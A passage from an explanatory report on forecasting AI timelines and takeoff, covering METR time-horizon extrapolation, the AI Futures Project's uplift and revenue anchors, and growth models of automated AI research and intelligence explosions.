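| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | March 2029 | Mid-2031 |

The date depends less on the threshold than on the growth rate. Tripling the threshold always adds 1.6 doublings, and even a threshold of a hundred work-years would delay the October 2028 date by only two years. An error in the growth rate, however, accumulates with every doubling.

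In April 2026 the AI Futures Project changed both inputs. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The lower horizon requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the new doubling time. With eight doublings still to go, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by a year.

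Lifland cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. That median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, even though the project lists a lower threshold only for Kokotajlo.

The required success rate also affects the date. Kokotajlo's threshold is for 80% success, while the 27-hour horizon is for 50%. If the ratio between the two horizons is still what it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, today's 80% horizon is about 7 hours. The 80% horizon would then reach a work-year in spring 2029, seven months after the 50% horizon. Replacing a company's programmers might require more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

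It isn't clear that any threshold is the right one. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The AI Futures Project itself doubts that there is a finite horizon at which a company could do without its programmers.

### If each doubling is faster than the last

The calculation above assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Superexponential growth speeds up, like Roodman's curve for world output. Let the first doubling take *D* and each later one take *q* times as long as the last, with *q* below 1. The total time for all the doublings is:

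*D* + *qD* + *q*²*D* + … = *D* / (1 − *q*)

The sum is finite although the number of doublings is not, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. An infinite horizon means that the AI can complete tasks of any length at the stated success rate. It does not mean unlimited ability. The first *n* doublings take *D*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*). Starting from 27 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, the waits are:

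| *q* | One work-year | Three work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 22 months | 28 months | Never |
| 0.9 | 17 months | 20 months | 36 months |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 15 months | 18 months |

Acceleration makes the choice of threshold less important, because the last doublings pass quickly. At a *q* of 0.8, thresholds of one work-year and three work-years are reached less than two months apart. The date depends mostly on *q*, which nobody can measure well yet. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of the paper's authors explained that they had left out a superexponential forecast because they could not choose between a speed-up of 10% per doubling and one of 20% without relying heavily on prior beliefs.

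The basic argument for this shape is that people can keep a project going for as long as it takes, so an AI that could do everything people can would have no finite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The argument seems right, but forecasters can't use it to work out when the acceleration begins, which could be long after AI has taken over most programming.

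Cotra gives a plausible and more specific reason why later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, while a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore finish projects of almost any size by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubts that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project well could itself be a two-month task.

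METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve (a hyperbolic curve also becomes infinite at a finite date). Doublings have become faster since then, but that could be a one-time increase in pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, attributes the faster pace to companies using more of their computing power for reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power and can't keep expanding so quickly.

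That post put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure. So neither the slowdown nor any further acceleration had shown up by then. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was faster, at 2.9 months, though the two figures come from different tasks. The record so far looks more like exponential growth at a faster rate since about 2024 than growth whose rate keeps rising. This doesn't rule out acceleration once AI does much of the research itself.

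### Coding uplift and revenue

Forecasters who agree on every measured horizon can still get very different dates if they choose different values of *q*. The AI Futures Project considered this and the unclear threshold serious weaknesses of its model. In August 2026 it added two other anchors, or ways of setting how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

The one it prefers is coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the project tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, and assumes that this grows exponentially. A simple version of the method needs three numbers, and the AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median for each:

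- **Uplift now: 2.** His evidence ranged from a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, to a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4.
- **Uplift needed for an Automated Coder: 20.** The full model gives 32 in its median case. The project expects the true figure to be lower, because the model ignores the possibility of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.
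- **Doubling time of uplift minus 1: 5 months.** Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, or a doubling every two months. Allowing for an unusually capable model at the end of that period gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a longer time partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

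Counting from August 2026, that gives an Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Change | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 months |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |

Present uplift has the largest effect here, and it is supposed to be the measured part. Subtracting 1 makes the problem worse at low values because it magnifies the relative differences between them. An uplift of 2 is less than twice an uplift of 1.2, but after the subtraction it is five times as large.

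The full model uses the same evidence, but represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve fitted to the present uplift and its growth rate. The project then reads off the point at which AI can do all coding work. The uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as that point approaches.

The revenue anchor uses the annual sales of the leading AI developer. These have grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the project uses:

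revenue = revenue today × 10^(rise in ECI ÷ 15)

It then guesses the leading company's revenue at the time that company first has an Automated Coder. Because the formula depends on capability rather than the date, a slowdown in building data centres would also delay the forecast. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, which matches an index rising by 15 points a year. The project expects growth to slow soon, so it uses five- to sevenfold instead.

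Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than the other two. It also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The revenue threshold is much harder to guess, and if revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months. The project gives uplift the most weight because uplift has a clearer threshold and its growth looks closer to exponential. But uplift is harder to measure than time horizons, so favoring it makes the threshold somewhat less uncertain and the current value more uncertain.

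### Do three matching dates make the forecast safer?

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The anchors are less independent than that suggests. Each has a threshold that no one has observed, and the same few people chose all of the thresholds after forecasting this milestone, or one much like it, for more than a year. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 will probably find a one-year horizon and a twentyfold uplift more natural than values that imply 2035, even without trying to make the results agree. The ranges are wide enough for such a preference to affect the forecast. Moving present uplift from 1.2 to 4 changes the date by about 20 months, and the revenue threshold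 could shift it by another year or more.

The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

All three anchors also rely on the same forecast of effective compute, so an error in it would move every date in the same direction. Much of the recent data comes from one company, Anthropic. Its Opus models pushed up the time-horizon trend in early 2026, its staff supplied the uplift surveys, and its sales supply much of the revenue trend. A good year for Anthropic therefore raises all three trends, even if the field as a whole is no closer to automating its programmers.

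The match is still informative, since dates of 2027, 2032 and 2040 would have shown that at least two of the methods were badly wrong. It would be stronger evidence if separate groups had set the inputs for each anchor without seeing the others' dates. Brendan Halstead, who added his own parameters in August, was reluctant to trust the combined result. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

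In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November the forecasts had changed again, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR had already estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI is already changing the growth rate that a simple extrapolation treats as constant.

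## How do models represent AI speeding up AI research?

Modellers calculate how much AI speeds up its own development using an equation that economists use for innovation in general. The Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all use a version of it. They differ mainly in what they count as research effort and in how AI adds to it.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995. For AI software it is:

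growth rate of *S* = θ × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

- *S* is software efficiency, which starts at 1.
- *R* is research effort. Depending on the model, this means money, labour, or experiments and the skill of the people choosing them.
- λ sets how much extra effort helps. At 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Most estimates are below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
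- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as software improves.
- θ is a constant that makes the equation match today's growth rate.

Economists call such models semi-endogenous. Research inside the model produces the growth, but growth only keeps its pace if research effort keeps rising.

To see why, suppose software efficiency is growing at 70% a year, which with continuous compounding means doubling every year. AI tools then double research effort, which stays at the new level. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its economic model, puts λ at about 0.4 for researchers' labour, based on data from the chess program Stockfish, and β at 0.32. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or 1.32, so growth jumps to 92%. It then slows as researchers use up the easier ideas. After 13 months, software is 2.4 times as efficient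 and growth is back to 70%.

| Years after the doubling | Growth with doubled effort | Growth with the original effort | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 70% | 1.32 |
| 1 | 71% | 57% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 37% | 33% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 23% | 22% | 1.08 |

The speed-up fades, but the gain in efficiency lasts. In the long run, software approaches 2.4 times the efficiency it would have had without the extra effort. That factor is 2^(λ/β), and the exponent, here 1.25, is the returns to research, *r*. A single boost from AI therefore produces a single gain. For growth to stay high, effort has to go on rising, which could happen if better software keeps producing more or better AI researchers, though progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

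Better software can add to research effort by reducing the compute needed to run AI, so that the same computers run more copies, or the compute needed to train it, so that the same computers produce a more capable system. Most models use a single variable, *S*, for both, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats them as separate cases, because having a thousand more researchers is not the same as having one better researcher.

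The starting growth rate also matters, because modellers choose θ to fit it. Davidson assumed in 2023 that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, and Epoch assumed a doubling time of about one year for GATE. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a recent estimate of 4.5 months for training efficiency, nearly seven times Davidson's rate.

### The Full Takeoff Model

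Davidson applies the growth equation separately to software and hardware, and lets AI take over research in both. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's three core production functions, which cover software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. Each divides the work into tasks.

The effective compute in the largest training run determines how many of these tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run worth 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, and one worth 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. Nobody has measured this gap of four orders of magnitude. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible, because the evidence conflicts:

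- A 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as Davidson put it, a tenfold larger brain would be enough to cross the gap, which suggests about two orders of magnitude of training compute.
- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
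- If AI can learn 20% of tasks from short episodes but needs month-long episodes to learn the rest, the gap is more than five.

Automation speeds up research in two ways. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, with twice as many working on each task, which doubles the output. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, because it runs in so many copies. How much that adds depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold up the rest. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is:

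minimum speed-up = 1 / (1 − *x*)

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − *x*)³

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies the research work done each year by 1.25 to 2. Automating 50% multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. The growth equation turns this extra work into faster progress, with diminishing returns. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, which limits the gain further.

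Davidson modelled investment more crudely. He assumed that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles every three years. Human labour and equipment in hardware research grow at 17% a year instead of about 4%. He based these rates loosely on precedents such as wartime munitions production and the growth of American defence and space research after the Second World War.

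Each refinement of the calculation changed the length of takeoff:

| Version | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 years |
| More detailed model of human investment | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Full model, Monte Carlo median | 3 years |

AI's contribution cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5. The Monte Carlo median is even lower, partly because Davidson redrew any set of inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many of the widest gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The simulation also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. A later run in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gave a median of 3.6 years.

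Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In the median results, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away.

The compute needed for AGI affects takeoff more than any other input. When Davidson lowered the median estimate of it from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. The size of the gap has the second-largest effect. If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of ability. So AI taking over a lot of work long before it can do everything would be evidence for a slow takeoff, but not for a late AGI.

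### GATE and the wider economy

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, whereas GATE calculates it. Its imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, choosing the split that makes people best off over time. Epoch AI calls the result an automation feedback loop, in which investment produces more capable AI, AI raises output, and higher output pays for more investment.

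As in Davidson's model, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. Above a threshold, the share of automated tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If the gap between that threshold and full automation is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Using more computation when a model runs can replace some of its training. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations that can use 100 times as much computation when it runs can do the same tasks as one trained with 10³¹.

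Research in GATE depends only on money. The research equations in the GATE paper contain no tasks, although the AI Futures Project describes GATE as splitting AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. AI speeds up research in GATE by making the world richer, which pays for more research. This effect is weak because Epoch estimates that doubling research spending adds only about 27% to research labour, and so lowers λ from 0.4 for labour to 0.14 for money. With that value, a tenfold increase in the budget speeds up software progress by only 38%.

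Epoch defends the use of money by arguing that it can pay for human or automated research. This is a reasonable simplification while salaries are a large part of the cost. It works less well once AI researchers are cheap, because a given budget should then buy much more research, but GATE keeps λ and θ constant. GATE therefore captures less of AI's direct effect on the speed of AI research than the other two models do, even though it has the most detailed economy.

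GATE does add some useful engineering detail. Better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new ones, and the model assumes that 30% of the stock wears out each year. Expanding the stock quickly is very expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a technical ceiling. If the best possible software is 10,000 times as efficient as today's, then once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, it grows at half the rate given by the basic equation.

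When Epoch AI announced the model, it reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. Economic growth rose to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year. Both results rely heavily on the planner knowing in advance that full automation is coming and what it will be worth, which leads it to spend enormous sums before AI earns anything. With the default inputs, it immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the outputs as precise predictions. Investment falls if users make the planner unsure whether full automation is possible, or if they reduce the payoff it expects from research to reflect that companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries.

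### Coding in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model represents a single AI company. It gave later dates than the AI 2027 models, mainly because it handled research automation differently. The modellers supply a forecast of the company's computing power and divide that power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. The same formulas apply throughout, but different parts of them matter as AI takes over coding, then research taste, and then surpasses the best human researchers.

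For each coding task, human and AI labour simply add up:

labour on a task = human labour + AI efficiency × computing power given to AI coders

AI efficiency is zero until the company has enough effective compute for AI to do the task. After that, it rises with effective compute. The company moves its people and computing power to wherever they help most.

The model combines the tasks with the same type of function as Davidson's, but with a tighter bottleneck. By default, automating a share *x* of coding multiplies total coding labour by at most 1/(1 − *x*)^1.5. Automating half the tasks gives at most a 2.8-fold increase, compared with 8-fold for research tasks in Davidson's model. At 90% automation, the maximum is 32-fold, compared with 1,000-fold. The model also takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because a hundred coders working in parallel can't do everything one coder working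 a hundred times as fast could.

Coding speeds up research by letting the company run more experiments, but experiments also need computing power. The model combines the two as follows:

experiment throughput = (α × *C*^ρ + (1 − α) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is coding labour after the square root, and *C* is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, which represents its own diminishing returns. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, with a median estimate of −0.155. Research effort, the *R* of the growth equation, is then:

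research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste multiplies throughput because a company whose experiments become twice as informative learns as much from one as it used to learn from two. The table shows how the parts interact if α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Change | Experiment throughput | Research effort if taste also doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the coding labour | × 2.9 | × 5.7 |
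| 10 times the experiment compute | × 2.0 | × 4.0 |
| Both | × 6.6 | × 13.2 |

In the model, a hundredfold increase in coding labour less than triples the number of experiments. As a result, an Automated Coder doesn't set off an explosion by itself in most runs, and the results depend heavily on research taste.

### Research taste

The model places human researchers on a bell curve. Someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies that value by about 1.5. AI moves up the same scale as its effective compute grows, and it replaces the judgement of every researcher it surpasses.

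The company's overall taste is the average across its researchers, so AI's taste adds little at first. An AI with the taste of a median researcher replaces the weaker half of the staff, but by the model's numbers this raises the average by only about 12%. An AI that matches the best researcher, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher, raises the average 3.4-fold. The time between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast it improves, and how much the faster coding helps.

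Averaging probably understates the influence of the best people, who decide what everyone else works on. Research could speed up sooner than the model implies if an AI takes over these decisions early, but replacing everyone else will matter less if a few exceptional people keep making them for longer than expected.

The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to how fast taste improves, an input the modellers had to guess. *TasteVal* (2026) has since compared AI systems with human experts at experimental research. It expresses better taste as a compute multiplier (how much more progress each unit of experiment compute produces) and plots this against each system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The measured slope is a better input than a guess, even though using it in the AI Futures Model requires the doubtful assumption that taste improves as much per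 index point in a leading company's research as it does on the test. The test also leaves some components of taste unmeasured.

### After AI has taken over all research

Once AI does all the research, human labour no longer enters the calculation, and taste keeps rising beyond the human range. The model's next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, this AI is 9.3 above it, and its experiments are worth about 50 times the median researcher's. The model caps taste, which lowers that figure somewhat.

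This extends a human scale far beyond the human range. The evidence that each standard deviation corresponds to about the same factor comes from a survey of 12 people and covers only that range. Nobody knows whether experiments 50 times as valuable exist.

Coding matters less and less at this stage because the company already has more coders than its experiment compute can support. The pace depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The results range from superintelligence within months to a rapid speedup that fades until the company gets more computing power. With Lifland's inputs, 43% of runs go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raised this to 60% in his own forecast, largely to allow for automation outside software research.

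### What each model leaves out

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | Human and AI labour, with equipment or experiment compute | Money | Coding labour and experiment compute, multiplied by taste |
| How AI speeds up research | By taking over research tasks and enlarging the economy | By enlarging the economy that pays for research | By taking over coding, then research taste |
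| Hardware research | Yes, with AI automation | Yes, without direct AI automation | No |
| Wider economy | Yes | Yes, in most detail | No |
| Investment | Set by hand, faster after "wake-up" | Chosen by a planner | Set by hand |
| Data | No | No | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms |
| Main drivers of the result | Compute needed for AGI, then the size of the gap | Size of the gap and the planner's willingness to invest | Time-horizon growth for the coding date; growth of taste for takeoff |

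Leaving out hardware matters more the longer takeoff lasts. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, compared with 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. Automating hardware research could therefore have a huge effect, but only after companies had built factories and installed the new chips. A six-month takeoff would end before most of that happened, but hardware could contribute a great deal to a five-year takeoff. The AI Futures Model therefore probably underestimates how fast AI would progress in its slower runs.

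A shortage of good training data for long or physical tasks could make all three forecasts too early, however much computing power companies have. Davidson thought a shortage could make takeoff faster or slower, depending on how quickly companies could produce more data. He also left out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to work, although he expected this to be short inside AI companies, which don't need to persuade customers or regulators before using their own systems.

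All three models use a single measure of software efficiency. One new method might halve the compute needed for something AI already does, while another makes a new kind of work possible, but the equations treat them the same if they save the same amount of compute. The GATE paper acknowledges that important thresholds could therefore arrive earlier or later than its model predicts, and the same is true of the other two models.

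*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists research taste, and separate research on software, hardware and data, as future extensions. METR instead simplified the AI Futures Model, cutting it from 33 parameters to 8. In the simpler version, AI never automates research completely, but most runs still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. This is not independent confirmation, because METR kept the growth equation and much of the original reasoning. But it does suggest that very fast progress in the 2030s doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model's most speculative assumption, that AI's research taste will go far beyond any human's.

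## When would faster AI research keep accelerating by itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He expected it to design even better successors, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) supported the idea with evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. According to Forethought, Yudkowsky expected the explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds". Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued for a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds*.

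Better AI does more research, but every discovery leaves fewer easy ones, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger, and the arguments above did not establish whether it is.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985 what the first effect would do by itself. Suppose computers double in speed in two years and AI then takes over the research behind the trend. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years in total. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that each doubling of computer speed has taken more labour and more money than the last, which this calculation leaves out.

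### A toy model with both effects

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adds the second effect. Their toy model starts when AI can do all AI research, and it keeps the stock of hardware fixed so that only software improves. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

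| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates and becomes infinite after 8 months |

The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the number of papers less than doubles.

The returns to research, *r*, express this as a single number. If software efficiency doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so the doubling ratio, *b*, is:

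*b* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The ratio *b* is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one, like the *q* used earlier for time horizons. When *r* is 1, *b* is also 1. An *r* of 3 gives a *b* of 0.63, so if the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take about ten weeks. An *r* of 0.7 gives a *b* of 1.35, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but if the first again takes a month, five still take only about ten months. That is a 32-fold improvement in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson roughly compare to the recent yearly progress from software and hardware together.

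### The condition in the growth equation

The growth equation from the previous section leads to the same condition. With research fully automated and hardware fixed, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, because the same computers can run proportionally more AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *S* gives:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^λ × *S*^(−β) = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

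Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so:

*b* = 2^(β − λ) = 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1))

The toy model assumes that λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work. With GATE's λ of 0.4 and *r* of 1.25, *b* is 0.95, so progress would accelerate only slightly. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, *b* would be 0.87. *r* therefore determines whether progress accelerates, and λ helps determine how quickly.

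### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers don't have to wait for full automation to estimate *r*, because human research also turns effort into better software:

*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every 12 months while research effort doubles every 18, *r* is 1.5. Epoch's researchers and their co-authors have estimated *r* for several fields. The figures below come from Eth and Davidson and from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

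| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but their ranges are wide. One range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, and the range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2.

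*r* is hard to estimate partly because research effort is hard to measure. Epoch uses the number of people publishing in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields and changes in the quality of researchers. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years. Some algorithms help much more at large scale than at small scale, so crediting the whole gain to research effort makes *r* look higher than it would be with fixed hardware.

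*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also gives reasons why *r* could be higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools and fine-tuning. They also measure the computation needed to train an AI, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to run each one. Nobody knows whether *r* is similar for training and running.

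### The same r can mean months or years

Chan and colleagues calculate what Epoch's estimates would imply if no other bottleneck appeared. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across three subfields, so *r* is about 1.4 and *b* is 0.76. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This calculation relies on a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. That is hard to believe, since some of their work would overlap. Keeping *r* the same and changing only λ gives very different results:

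| λ | *b* | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.82 | 23 months |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 6 years |

The lowest value is Davidson and Houlden's median, which also allows for research needing both computing power and labour. Two forecasters who agree on *r* could therefore disagree by years about how soon an explosion becomes dramatic.

However, starting at today's pace is a cautious assumption. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if an expert-level AI needs about as much of it to run as today's models do. Research would probably speed up a great deal as soon as AI took it over, before the feedback loop had any effect.

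### How big an explosion?

Davidson and Houlden's report for Forethought includes that initial speed-up. They imagine AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their model, labour provides half of the research input, and extra copies add less than extra speed because copies duplicate work:

30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Their other estimates for AI at about this level, which relied heavily on interviews with AI researchers, ranged from 5 to 28. They settled on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

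For *r*, they began with Epoch's estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
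| Researchers use up good ideas before full automation | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Only the starting estimate is close to a measurement. The adjustments almost triple it, then bring it below its starting value. The doubling for more capable AI matters most. Without it, the estimate would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

Davidson and Houlden checked this by estimating *r* from cheaper copies alone, and got 1 to 2. This estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments, so it supports a value above 1 less strongly than it seems to.

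Software efficiency also has a ceiling in the model. Davidson and Houlden guess that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below this ceiling when AI takes over research. Gaining two to six of these would make AI training as efficient as a person's learning over a lifetime. The rest would come from improving on the brain, for instance with more and better training data. As software approaches the ceiling, *r* falls steadily to zero. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress begins to slow.

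Running the model many times gave these probabilities:

| AI progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Making 30 years of progress in one year would take a fundamentally new approach to AI or implausibly large gains in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect progress to be far slower than in an explosion lasting days or seconds, but still fast enough to produce AI well beyond top human experts within a year.

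The 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year doesn't depend on progress accelerating after the initial jump. The paper attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so a steady eightfold speed-up would produce eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of progress overall. Its distribution for *r* also gives about a 60% chance that *r* starts above 1, but that is a separate result. Reaching ten years of progress in one year usually does require sustained acceleration, along with a distant ceiling on progress.

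These probabilities are based on computing power staying fixed, which is a cautious assumption. In a version where AI gradually speeds up research before taking it over, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%. That version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement, because researchers have not yet used up the ideas that come before full automation.

### The AI 2027 takeoff model and research taste

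The AI 2027 takeoff model, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, relied less on past algorithmic progress. They listed milestones from the superhuman coder to superintelligence and estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each to the next. They then divided each estimate by the speed-up from AI, which rises between milestones. For example, a step that would take people ten years would take one year with a tenfold speed-up.

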